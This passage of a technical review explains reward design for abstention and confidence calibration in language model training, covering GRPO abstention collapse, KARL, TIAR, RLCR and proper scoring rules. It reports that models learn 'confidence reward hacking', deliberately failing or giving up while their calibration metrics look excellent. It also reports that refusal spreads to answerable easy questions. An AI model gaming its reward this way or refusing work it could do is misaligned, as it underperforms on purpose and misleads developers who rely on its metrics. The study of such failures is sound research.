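Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model, known as a KL penalty or KL anchor. This penalty can fail to prevent the collapse, because its pull towards the original model fades along with the reward signal. Its slope is *a*(1 − *a*)(*v* − *v*₀), where *v*₀ is the starting value of *v*, and the same small factor *a*(1 − *a*) appears in the slope of the reward.

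Their theory requires that answering every question loses points on average, that the model can choose to abstain during training, and that it decides when to answer using shared parameters with limited flexibility. If each question had its own freely adjustable *v*, the model would go back to answering the easy questions and end up abstaining only on the hard ones.

Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5 1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard factual questions. They restricted the model's first token to a choice between answering and refusing, so they could directly measure the probability that it would answer. On 500 easy questions held out from training, the median probability fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so the drop was not due to lost knowledge. In a control experiment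 that removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. This is strong evidence that refusal had spread from the hard questions to the easy ones. These runs did not use GRPO, so its way of scaling rewards cannot be the cause.

A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed by step ten. It stayed collapsed for about 6,000 steps and then recovered on many of the easy questions, so the collapse isn't always permanent. Few developers would wait that long, especially since they would see no reason to in the training curve. For example, if half the questions have a success probability of 0.95, half have 0.10, and the penalty for a wrong answer is 3, then answering everything scores −0.9 on average, abstaining on everything scores 0, and answering only the easy half scores 0.4. As a model collapses, its average reward rises from −0.9 to 0, which looks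 like steady progress.

The first condition may also explain why Wei and colleagues had more success, as Che and colleagues suggest. Before training, Llama with retrieved documents had slightly more right answers than wrong ones on CRAG, so answering did not lose points on average. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, wrong answers outnumbered right ones by 17 percentage points for Llama and 22 for Qwen. But starting with more wrong answers than right ones does not always lead a model to abstain on every question. Without documents, Qwen began with 17 percentage points more wrong answers than right ones on CRAG, and after Wei and colleagues' training it still answered about a third of the questions.

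### When the size of the penalty stops mattering

GRPO can also cancel out the size of the penalty. After subtracting the group's average reward, it divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. In the group of six wrong answers and two abstentions, this gives each abstention an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58. With a penalty of 9, the gap between the rewards is nine times as large, but so is the standard deviation, so the advantages are unchanged. The same happens in any group with only two kinds of outcome, so the size of the penalty affects the update only when a group contains a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention.

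Che and colleagues work out the consequence for a model that answers so seldom that a group usually contains at most one answer. A right answer then gets a positive advantage, and a wrong one gets a negative advantage of the same size, whatever the penalty. Training therefore makes answering more likely whenever *p*, the chance of being right, is above 50%. A designer who chose a penalty of 9 to set a 90% threshold would be training the model to answer even questions it gets right only 60% of the time. The researchers confirmed part of this by training a small component on top of a frozen model. When answers were rare, penalties of 1, 4 and 9 all had the same effect.

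This may partly explain a disappointing result in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They tried to train one model to obey any threshold, in effect using open rubrics as training data. For each mathematics problem, they drew a threshold at random between 0 and 1, stated it in the prompt and set the penalty to match. They trained Qwen3 4B with GRPO and tested it on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition.

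The model became more cautious overall, but its refusal rate hardly depended on the threshold in the prompt. At a threshold of 0, where refusing can never help, it still refused some problems, and its accuracy was often lower than that of a model trained with the binary reward. At a threshold of 1, where no answer is worth the risk, it still gave some wrong answers.

Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to noisy optimisation, but the way GRPO scales rewards within each group suggests a more specific cause. At a threshold of 5%, the penalty for a wrong answer is only about 0.05 points, yet in a group of wrong answers and abstentions, GRPO pushes the model towards abstaining as strongly as it would at a threshold of 95%. The researchers did not test this explanation, and it cannot be complete, because groups that also contain correct answers still reflect the size of the penalty. The experiment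 was also preliminary, with a small model and results for only 60 training steps, so a larger model or a longer run might still succeed. The frontier models in the open-rubric study did adjust their abstentions to the stated threshold, although by too little.

### Changing the credit during training

Gao and colleagues designed KARL to avoid the collapse by making each response's reward depend on the other responses in its group. If at least one response is right, the question counts as solvable, and both abstentions and wrong answers get −1. If none is right, an abstention gets +1 and a wrong answer gets −1. Training has two stages. In the first, half the questions use the new reward and the other half use the binary reward, under which groups containing only wrong answers and abstentions have no effect on training. In the second stage, all questions use the new reward.

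The table compares the results on NaturalQuestions. Each cell gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0 | 23.0 / 44.5 / 32.5 |
| Binary reward | 56.3 / 43.7 / 0.0 | 37.0 / 63.0 / 0.0 |
| Fixed penalty of 1 | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6 | 11.9 / 5.1 / 83.0 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 16.7 / 40.6 | 26.3 / 24.2 / 49.5 |

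KARL gives more right answers than the fixed penalty for both models, but also more wrong ones. It scores clearly higher on the reliability measure that Gao and colleagues use to rank the methods, which favours models that answer more often. On right answers minus wrong ones, KARL is ahead for Llama (26.0 to 23.4) but behind for Qwen (2.1 to 6.8). So some of what looks like excessive caution in the Qwen model is appropriate for a model that knows few of the answers and should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right.

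KARL's reward sets a threshold below 50%. Suppose the other seven responses in a group of eight all attempt an answer, and each attempt has probability *p* of being correct. Attempting an answer earns 2*p* − 1 on average. Abstaining earns +1 if all seven are wrong, which has probability (1 − *p*)⁷, and −1 otherwise. Attempting is therefore better when *p* is above (1 − *p*)⁷, which is true when *p* is above about 20%. (This calculation ignores GRPO's scaling.) KARL avoids the collapse partly by rewarding answers that a 50% threshold would rule out, and this lower threshold may suit a trivia game better than a medical service.

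The order of the stages matters too. When Gao and colleagues used only the binary reward in the first stage, abstentions disappeared. They did not return in the second stage, because GRPO can reinforce an abstention only if the model sometimes produces one.

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also varies the credit from question to question. It estimates *p* as the share of right answers among the attempts in a group and gives abstentions an extra 1 − 2*p*, which is 1 when every attempt fails and −1 when every attempt succeeds. This term is added after GRPO has scaled the rewards. An earlier version changed the reward itself, which raised the group's average reward on hard questions and so weakened the signal from the rare right answers. That version lowered accuracy by 0.8 points compared with a fixed penalty.

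TIAR leaves the threshold at 50%, the same as with a fixed penalty of 1, because before scaling, attempting an answer is worth 2*p* − 1 and abstaining is worth 1 − 2*p*. But it does make the training signal stronger. In the group of six wrong answers and two abstentions, TIAR raises each abstention's advantage from 1.73 to 2.73. Gao and colleagues blame groups like this for the collapse, and KARL reduces their influence early in training, whereas TIAR increases it.

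Pan and colleagues report no collapse, but they trained for only 20 steps on 656 CRAG questions. Their evidence for an improvement is weak. TIAR had a better abstention score than the fixed penalty on 17 of the 31 test sets in *AbstentionBench*, and 31 flips of a fair coin would give at least 17 heads about 36% of the time. Each result comes from a single training run. Applying the adjustment at 0.3 of full strength made both accuracy and abstention much worse, while applying it at half or full strength did not, which is hard to explain except as instability in training.

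### Replacing the abstention with a number

When a model abstains, it tells users little, even if its threshold is exactly right. With a threshold of 75%, it gives the same "I don't know" when its best answer has a 70% chance of being right as when that chance is 2%. A model that has narrowed the sinking of the Titanic to 1911 or 1912 gives the same reply as one that cannot name the century, although its guess would have been useful to someone who only needed a rough date. Kalai and colleagues call their division of replies into right, wrong and abstained "deliberately simple" and would like evaluations to handle replies such as "I would guess".

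Asking the same question at several thresholds recovers some of the missing information about the model's confidence. If a model answers at 50% but abstains at 75%, its probability of being correct is presumably between the two. But it is simpler to have the model give a probability with its answer and let the developer or user decide which answers to withhold, since a single trained model can then serve every threshold.

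To avoid collapse, Che and colleagues recommend making the model answer every question during training and letting it abstain only afterward, when its confidence estimate is below a chosen threshold. They train it with a reward for correctness and a proper scoring rule for the confidence estimate. Because the model always produces both an answer and an estimate, it cannot stop answering and lose its training signal. On the same mixture of questions that had caused the collapse, the share that the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. However, the researchers used a small added component to read the confidence from the network's internal activity. They did not test whether the method works when the model writes its confidence as a number.

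Wu and colleagues tested written confidence after their attempt with stated thresholds failed. They averaged the abstention reward over all thresholds, which produces a proper scoring rule, and trained the model to write a probability beside each answer. They also tried a method that needs no written number and instead uses the critic from PPO, an older alternative to GRPO. The critic is a second network trained to predict the reward, so when the reward depends only on correctness, its prediction estimates *p*. The table gives results on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, with a smoothed version of ECE as the calibration error.

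| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, binary reward | 36.1% | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3 4B, trained to state confidence | 39.5% | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 4B, critic's prediction | 38.7% | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5, asked for its confidence | 68.0% | 0.71 | 0.16 |

Neither method reduced the small model's accuracy, and both made it better than GPT-5 at separating right answers from wrong ones, although GPT-5 is much better at math. The comparison somewhat favors the small model, because Wu and colleagues trained it on this kind of problem and only prompted GPT-5.

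They then tested the small models on SimpleQA, whose factual questions are very different from the training problems. The model trained to state its confidence answered correctly only 6% of the time. Its AUROC was 0.70, compared with 0.56 for the original model, so some of its ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones carried over. Its calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.45 but well above Grok 4's 0.31. Given its low accuracy, an error of 0.46 means its stated confidence still averaged about 50%. The critic had a slightly better AUROC, at 0.73, but a higher calibration error, at 0.67.

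## Can one reward ask for both the best answer and a truthful confidence?

A language model chooses the answer whose correctness it then forecasts, whereas a weather forecaster has no control over whether it rains. Under a proper scoring rule, the model's expected reward for any given answer is highest when it reports its true confidence. This does not ensure that a good answer gets more reward than a bad one.

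If the reward is the Brier score alone, a truthful model whose answer has success probability *p* earns −*p*(1 − *p*) on average. A model that writes nonsense and states 0% confidence always earns zero, the highest possible score. The only other way to earn zero on average is to give an answer that is certain to be right and state 100%. Training on this reward could therefore produce a model that is perfectly calibrated but useless. The log score has the same flaw, since a correct forecast of certain failure also earns its maximum of zero.

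The Brier score can also fail to favor the more likely of two plausible answers. Suppose a model gives 1912 a 60% chance of being the year the Titanic sank and 1911 a 40% chance. If it reports its confidence truthfully, it earns −0.24 on average with either year, because *p*(1 − *p*) is the same for 0.6 and 0.4.

### Adding a reward for being right

RLCR, the method of Damani and colleagues, adds the binary correctness reward to the Brier reward. The total is 1 − (1 − *q*)² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one, where *q* is the model's stated confidence. At 90% confidence, a right answer gets 0.99 and a wrong one gets −0.81.

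The correctness reward is worth *p* on average, and the Brier reward is worth −(*q* − *p*)² − *p*(1 − *p*). Their sum is

*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The stated confidence *q* appears only in the last term, which is zero when *q* = *p*, so the truthful report is best for any answer. A truthful model's expected reward is then *p*², which rises with *p*, so the best answer is the one most likely to be right. These are the two parts of the theorem that Damani and colleagues prove for RLCR.

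In the Titanic example, answering 1912 with a stated confidence of 60% now earns 0.36 on average, and answering 1911 with 40% earns 0.16. Nonsense with a stated 0% still earns nothing. Even if the model answers 1912 and claims to be certain, it loses only 0.16 for overconfidence and averages 0.20, which is more than it could earn with 1911.

The gap between the two truthful answers is 0.20, the same as under the binary reward, but only because their success probabilities happen to sum to 1. For two answers with success probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, the gap under RLCR is the binary reward's gap multiplied by *p*₁ + *p*₂. With probabilities of 15% and 5%, the gap would be 0.02 under RLCR, compared with 0.10 under the binary reward. The incentive to find a better answer never reverses, but it is weak when every answer is unlikely to be correct.

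### How heavy can the confidence score be?

RLCR gives correctness and confidence equal weight. A developer who cared more about calibration might multiply the Brier term by some number *k*. A truthful model would then earn

*p* − *kp*(1 − *p*) = *p*(1 − *k* + *kp*).

If *k* is 1 or less, the expected reward for answering is never negative. If *k* is above 1, it is negative whenever *p* is below (*k* − 1)/*k*, and the model would do better to give up, which earns 0. With *k* = 2, giving up is better on every question where the model's best answer has less than a 50% chance of being right.

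Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, use the term "confidence reward hacking" for when a model fails on purpose, or abstains where an abstention counts as wrong, so that it can accurately predict its failure. The table gives the average reward of a truthful model under several reward functions. Giving up earns zero or very nearly zero in every row, so the model would do better to give up on a question with a negative entry.

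| Reward | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.3 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.7 | *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score alone | −0.09 | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.21 | −0.09 |
| Correctness + Brier (RLCR) | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | −0.08 | −0.12 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Correctness + log | −0.23 | −0.31 | −0.19 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| Correctness + 0.19 × log | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.84 |

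The log score with a weight of 1 is worse than the doubled Brier score, because the model gets a higher reward by giving up whenever *p* is below about 0.65. That includes some questions it would get right more often than not.

Damani and colleagues had already warned that the log score can favour wrong answers because it has no lower bound. With a log weight of *k*, a right answer given with confidence *q* earns 1 + *k* log *q*, which falls without limit as *q* approaches zero, while a wrong answer with the same confidence earns close to zero. Reducing *k* shrinks the range of questions where this matters but never eliminates it.

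Clipping, which means setting a lowest and a highest confidence that the model can state, puts a floor under the loss. If the lowest confidence is *ε*, the developer can choose *k* so that a right answer at *ε* earns at least as much as a wrong one. This requires 1 + *k* log *ε* ≥ *k* log(1 − *ε*), or

*k* ≤ 1 / log[(1 − *ε*)/*ε*].

Tan and colleagues had models state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, then converted it to a probability between 1/202 and 201/202. They set *k* to 1/log 202, or about 0.19, which satisfies the condition. The smaller weight was needed as well as the clipping, because with the same limits and *k* = 1, a right answer at the lowest confidence would receive a reward of about −4.3 and a wrong one about 0.

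Wu and colleagues propose a clipped log reward with this weight built in. At the highest confidence, a right answer earns the maximum reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns the minimum of −1. At the lowest confidence, both earn 0. Tan and colleagues trace the idea of a clipped log reward to Shuford, Albert and Massengill, who described a truncated log score in 1966.

### Which rewards are safe?

Tan and colleagues work out exactly which rewards rule out this kind of hacking. They let the rewards for a right and a wrong answer, written *S*(*q*, 1) and *S*(*q*, 0) as for a scoring rule, be any two smooth functions of the stated confidence *q*. *G*(*p*) is again the average reward of a truthful model. For a proper score, *G* is convex. For the best answer to be worth giving, *G* must also never fall as *p* rises.

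If *G* does fall somewhere, a model can take advantage of it while staying perfectly calibrated. Under the doubled Brier score, *G* is −0.12 at *p* = 0.3 and −0.08 at *p* = 0.1. A model whose best answer has a 30% chance could give that answer a third of the time, write nonsense otherwise and always state 10%. Its chance of being right really would be 10%, so its report would be truthful, and it would earn −0.08 instead of −0.12. (Giving up altogether would earn more still. Because *G* is convex, a half-hearted attempt never beats both a full attempt and none.)

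Checking that *G* never falls takes only one comparison. The slope of *G* at *p* is *S*(*p*, 1) − *S*(*p*, 0), the difference between the rewards for a right and a wrong answer at that confidence. Under a proper score, a right answer never earns less as confidence rises and a wrong one never earns more, so this difference is smallest when confidence is close to zero. A proper reward is therefore safe exactly when a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at near-zero confidence.

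RLCR only just passes, because right and wrong answers both earn 0 at zero confidence. With a Brier weight of *k*, a right answer at zero confidence earns 1 − *k*, so any weight above 1 fails. The unclipped log score fails at every positive weight. The binary correctness reward passes easily, but it ignores the stated confidence.

The size of the penalty for a confident mistake makes no difference. A reward of *q* for a right answer and *q* + log(1 − *q*) for a wrong one is proper and safe, even though that penalty has no limit. Damani and colleagues describe the requirement as a bounded scoring rule, but their formal condition limits only how much worse a right answer can score than a wrong one.

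Tan and colleagues' result assumes that confidence can take any value between 0 and 1, but models usually write whole percentages. They prove that rounding does little harm, because the best percentage to state is always one of the two on either side of the true probability.

### From abstention thresholds to a proper score

Abstention penalties can produce the same family of rewards. For a confidence threshold *t*, a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −*t*/(1 − *t*). Suppose many users each have a different threshold, and the model gives them all one answer with one stated confidence *q*. Users whose threshold is at or below *q* accept the answer, and the others treat it as an abstention.

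A user with threshold *t* who accepts the answer contributes, on average,

*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

This is positive when *t* is below *p* and negative when *t* is above it. The model therefore earns the most by stating *q* = *p*, because then everyone with a threshold below *p* accepts the answer and everyone else declines it. If the model overstates its confidence, some users accept an answer that is too risky for them, and if it understates its confidence, some decline one they should have accepted.

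Let *w*(*t*) be the weight the developer gives to users with threshold *t*. The model's expected reward is then

∫₀^*q* *w*(*t*) · (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*) d*t*.

The argument above works for each threshold separately, so the total is a strictly proper score for any weights that are positive everywhere, as long as the integral is finite. With *w*(*t*) = 2(1 − *t*), the factor 1 − *t* cancels, leaving

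∫₀^*q* 2(*p* − *t*) d*t* = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²,

which is exactly the RLCR reward.

Wu and colleagues use a different scale, so they reach the same reward with equal weight on every threshold. At threshold *t*, they give 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2*t* − 1 for an abstention. Subtracting 2*t* − 1 from all three gives 2(1 − *t*), −2*t* and 0, which is the penalty scheme multiplied by 2(1 − *t*). On their scale, a developer who uses RLCR trains for users whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

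Tan and colleagues prove that every safe reward has this form, plus a fixed amount for right answers and another, no larger, for wrong ones. So choosing a reward means deciding how much weight to give each threshold. The log score gives threshold *t* a weight proportional to 1/*t*, and these weights add up to infinity near zero. Clipping avoids this by leaving out the lowest thresholds.

### Do models learn to give up?

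A reward that favours giving up does harm only if the model learns to exploit it during training. According to Tan and colleagues, Damani and colleagues tried some hackable rewards without finding clear evidence of hacking. Tan and colleagues then tested for hacking on a larger scale. They mainly used Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model, and trained it separately on four datasets. BigMath and DeepMath-103K contain mathematics problems. HotpotQA supplies ten sources with each question, two of them relevant. For HotpotQA-Modified, they removed two of the ten sources at random, so that a third of the questions lost one relevant source and another third lost both.

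They trained with a variant of GRPO and counted abstentions as wrong. The table shows the percentage of answers that were right.

| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath | HotpotQA | HotpotQA-Modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 25.0 | 16.3 | 43.6 | 27.9 |
| Correctness only | 67.4 | 42.4 | 65.7 | 42.0 |
| Brier or log score alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RLCR | 66.8 | 40.6 | 65.0 | 41.7 |
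| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 67.1 | 0.0 | 65.1 | 28.6 |
| Correctness + log | 63.4 | 0.0 | 64.7 | 9.5 |
| Correctness + 0.19 × log | 66.6 | 43.3 | 65.4 | 41.9 |

When the reward was only a scoring rule, the model learned to get everything wrong on all four datasets, as the theory predicts. Its ECE was close to zero because it stated the lowest possible confidence for answers that were almost never right. RLCR and the log score with the smaller weight kept accuracy within about two points of that achieved with the binary reward.

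The two hackable rewards reduced accuracy the most on DeepMath and HotpotQA-Modified. On both datasets, the model trained for correctness alone was right only 42% of the time, so on many questions the chance of being right was low enough that giving up earned more reward. The losses on HotpotQA-Modified were also concentrated on the questions where the theory predicts them. Compared with training for correctness alone, the doubled Brier score cut right answers by 16% on questions that kept both relevant sources and by 54% on questions that had lost both.

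In responses from the last step of that training run, the model guessed on some questions and gave up on others. On one question, all eight responses named the same production company, with a stated confidence of 60% or 70%. On another, the model guessed with similar confidence in two responses and gave up in six, writing "Unknown" or something like it with a confidence of 0. On a third, it gave up in all eight. Tan and colleagues picked these examples by hand, but the accuracy figures fit the same pattern.

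Calibration measures would not have revealed the problem. On HotpotQA-Modified, the model trained with correctness plus the log score had an ECE of 0.02 and an AUROC of 0.97, both better than RLCR's 0.06 and 0.75. A developer looking only at those numbers would have chosen it over RLCR, even though it was right less than a quarter as often. Overall accuracy can also mislead during training, since gains on easy questions may raise it while the model abandons hard ones.

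The theory is less accurate at predicting how often a model will give up. On the hardest third of BigMath, the model trained for correctness alone was right 32% of the time, so training with the doubled Brier score should have made the model give up on many of those problems, but accuracy there barely changed. On DeepMath, the model trained with the doubled Brier score gave up on every problem, even in the easiest third, where training for correctness alone brought accuracy to 53%. It must have had a better than 50% chance of solving some of those problems, and would have earned more reward by answering them. Che and colleagues saw refusal spread from hard questions to easy ones in a similar way, and the cause may be the same.

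Results from two other small models, Qwen 3 4B and Gemma 4 E2B, were mixed. On HotpotQA-Modified, Qwen 3 was right 44% of the time after training for correctness alone, 37% with the doubled Brier score and 33% with the log score. On the hardest questions, it abstained 6% of the time after training for correctness alone, 53% with the doubled Brier score and 66% with the log score. Gemma's accuracy fell from 40% to 30% with the doubled Brier score but rose slightly with the log score, although in theory the log score creates a stronger incentive to give up.

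On DeepMath, neither hackable reward seemed to hurt Qwen 3. Its accuracy with the log score was 79%, the highest of all the rewards, so its chance of solving most problems was probably too high for giving up to be the better choice. The comparison with training for correctness alone is unreliable, because more than half of that model's test responses were badly formatted. The experiments are strong evidence that models can find the loophole, but they don't show when a developer should expect it.

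A model trained with a safe reward can still abstain more often than one trained with the binary reward. On the hardest questions in HotpotQA-Modified, Qwen 3 abstained 27% of the time before training, 25% after training with RLCR, and 6% after training with the binary reward. Its accuracy on those questions was about two points lower with RLCR than with the binary reward. One possible reason is that an answer with a 10% chance of being right gets, on average, only 0.01 more reward than abstaining under RLCR, compared with 0.10 more under the binary reward. With Gemma, however, RLCR led to few abstentions and higher accuracy than the binary reward, so the effect may depend on the model or on chance in a single run.

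Some developers may want a model to write "Unknown, 0%" when it has little idea of the answer. A weight *k* above 1 makes giving up the better choice when the model's confidence is below (*k* − 1)/*k*. This threshold is 50% for a weight of 2 and 75% for a weight of 4. Tan and colleagues describe a general way to build such rewards. But the model then decides during training whether to answer, and the DeepMath results show that it may stop answering entirely.

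### Which errors should cost more?

The weights on different thresholds also determine whether the reward penalizes overconfidence or underconfidence more. If a model states 70% when its true success probability is 50%, users with thresholds between 50% and 70% accept an answer they should have declined. If it states 30%, users with thresholds between 30% and 50% decline an answer they should have accepted. Under RLCR, both errors lower the expected reward by 0.04, the square of the gap between the stated confidence and the true probability.

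A developer can penalize overconfidence and underconfidence unequally and still make the truthful report earn the highest expected reward. Giving every threshold the same weight on the penalty scale produces a reward of *q* for a right answer and *q* + log(1 − *q*) for a wrong one, which Tan and colleagues call the Brier-log hybrid. In the same example, stating 70% lowers the expected reward by 0.055, and stating 30% lowers it by 0.032. They also define a family of rewards, Overconfidence-*k*, that put more weight on low thresholds. (Here *k* measures how skewed the weights are and is unrelated to the Brier weight.) Under Overconfidence-4, stating 70% lowers the expected reward by 0.022, and stating 30% lowers it by 0.032. A matching family, Underconfidence-*k*, lies between RLCR and the hybrid.

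These differences matter only because models sometimes misstate their probability of success. A developer may prefer that a model err in one direction rather than the other. On medical questions, for instance, understating confidence may be better than overstating it.

Tan and colleagues ordered their safe rewards from the most lenient towards overconfidence to the harshest. The table shows Qwen 2.5 3B's average confidence minus its accuracy after training, in percentage points. Negative numbers mean underconfidence.

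| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath | HotpotQA | HotpotQA-Modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32 | 57 | 33 | 55 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 18 | 8 | 33 | 23 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 4 | 1 | 13 | 1 |
| RLCR | 2 | −1 | 12 | 6 |
| Underconfidence-4 | −4 | −4 | 11 | 6 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 1 | −3 | 11 | 5 |

Overconfidence generally decreases down the table, as the theory predicts, but most of the change comes in the first three rows. From Overconfidence-4 onwards, the rewards differ by at most eight points and are not always in the predicted order. On HotpotQA, every reward left the model at least ten points overconfident, including those designed to favor underconfidence. The results are good evidence that some penalty for misplaced confidence is much better than none, but weaker evidence that a developer can control whether the remaining error is overconfidence or underconfidence.

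Some of the irregularities may be due to chance in training. In several of the first runs on HotpotQA-Modified, including one with RLCR, average confidence got stuck near 10% for hundreds of steps while accuracy kept improving. The model often wrote that it was very sure and then gave a confidence of 10, apparently treating the 0-to-100 scale as 0-to-10. Tan and colleagues repeated those runs and reported the new results, in which the problem mostly did not recur.

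A reward that leans towards underconfidence can also reduce accuracy, even when it gives the model no reason to fail on purpose. On DeepMath, the model trained with the Brier-log hybrid was right 26% of the time, compared with 41% for RLCR and 42% for correctness alone. Tan and colleagues suggest that the harsh penalty for confident mistakes slows learning. The model starts out overconfident, so the reward at first favours responses with low stated confidence. Those responses are less likely to be right, so the model has fewer right answers to learn from.

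## What happened when models were trained on confidence scores?

A safe reward removes the incentive to fail on purpose, but a model might still learn little about how likely it is to be right, or learn something that holds only for the training questions. Damani and colleagues examined both possibilities when they compared RLCR with the binary correctness reward. Their main model was Qwen2.5-7B, taken straight from pretraining.

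In each response, the model reasoned about the question, gave an answer, briefly analyzed what might be wrong with that answer, and stated a confidence between 0 and 1. The researchers trained the model with GRPO but skipped its step of dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation, following earlier work on forecasting real events. This change may help the model learn from its worst confidence errors.

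### Training with missing evidence

The first training set had 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. A third of the questions came with both paragraphs needed to answer them, a third with only one, and a third with neither. One question with neither asked for the nationality of Jacques Sernas, an actor in *Fugitive in Trieste*. The model trained with RLCR answered "French" with 40% confidence, noting that he had appeared in French and Italian films but that no paragraph gave his nationality. The model trained with the binary reward answered "American". The reference answer was "Lithuanian-born French", and the scoring required an exact match.

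Damani and colleagues also used separate predictors to estimate confidence in the binary-trained model's answers. They trained two classifiers, both copies of Qwen2.5-7B, to predict from the question and the full response whether the answer was right. One was trained with the log score and the other with the Brier score. A linear probe, which needed less compute, made the same prediction from the binary-trained model's internal activity using a single layer. The table gives results on 1,000 HotpotQA questions with all the evidence present, and averages over six sets of questions unlike those in training.

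| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Unfamiliar accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Binary reward, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Binary reward, answer-token probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Binary reward, log-score classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
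| Binary reward, Brier classifier | 63.0% | 0.65 | 0.09 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Binary reward, linear probe | 63.0% | 0.55 | 0.10 | 53.9% | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The margin of error on each HotpotQA accuracy is about three points, so the 0.9-point gap between RLCR and the binary reward could easily be chance. The difference in ECE is much too large to be chance. An ECE of 0.03 is about as low as a test of this size can measure, because random variation alone would give a perfectly calibrated model about that ECE if it spread 1,000 answers evenly over ten bins. The log-score classifier came close, at 0.07, but it requires running a second model of the same size for every answer.

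### Does calibration carry over to unfamiliar questions?

On the six unfamiliar datasets, RLCR's average ECE was 0.21, which is less than half that of the model trained with the binary reward but still a large error.

| Questions | RLCR accuracy | RLCR ECE | Binary reward ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.1% | 0.34 | 0.88 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 41.5% | 0.16 | 0.60 |
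| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 45.4% | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 60.8% | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.3% | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The RLCR model was overconfident on SimpleQA, where its accuracy was 12% but its ECE implies an average confidence of roughly 46%. It was underconfident on CommonsenseQA, where its accuracy was 91% but the implied average was roughly 61%. Its confidence was higher on the dataset where it was more accurate, but by much less than the difference in accuracy. The binary-trained model stated between 85% and 100% confidence on everything, which happened to suit CommonsenseQA.

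A model that gave the same answers as the RLCR model but always stated 50% confidence would have an average ECE of 0.23 on these six sets, almost as good as RLCR's 0.21. The low ECE is therefore weak evidence that calibration transferred. AUROC is better evidence, because a constant confidence would score 0.50 and the RLCR model averaged 0.68. The model's confidence still partly distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones, but it reflected the overall difficulty of a new kind of question much less well.

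RLCR's higher accuracy on unfamiliar questions came almost entirely from the two mathematics sets. Training on HotpotQA with the binary reward lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 47% to 39%, while training with RLCR lowered it to 45%.

Damani and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other models. On HotpotQA, OLMo 2 7B had an ECE of 0.09 with RLCR and 0.38 with the binary reward. Qwen3 8B had 0.23 and 0.36, so the earlier, near-perfect 0.03 is not typical. On unfamiliar questions, ECE was also well below the binary reward's with RLCR, at 0.20 versus 0.48 for OLMo 2 and 0.17 versus 0.29 for Qwen3.

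### Mathematics and a supervised warm-up

The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. Averaged over three mathematics tests, accuracy was 72.7% with RLCR and 72.9% with the binary reward, while ECE was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with the binary reward. The separate classifiers had the same ECE as RLCR and a better AUROC, 0.78 compared with 0.67.

One reason may be that the model's analyses of its mathematics were often generic. It would write that a problem was open to interpretation without checking any particular step. To improve these analyses, Damani and colleagues added a warm-up stage before RLCR. DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, wrote analyses of 500 of Qwen's solutions, and Qwen learned to imitate them. After this warm-up, RLCR's AUROC on mathematics rose to 0.78 and its ECE fell to 0.08. On five unfamiliar sets of questions,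 ECE fell from 0.25 to 0.18.

However, accuracy on the unfamiliar sets dropped from 50.9% to 43.8%. The researchers read the responses and found that the model often reached the right answer in its reasoning but then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%, with an ECE of 0.21. So most of the drop came from a formatting habit the model had picked up from mathematics, rather than from lost knowledge.

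### Using confidence to choose between answers

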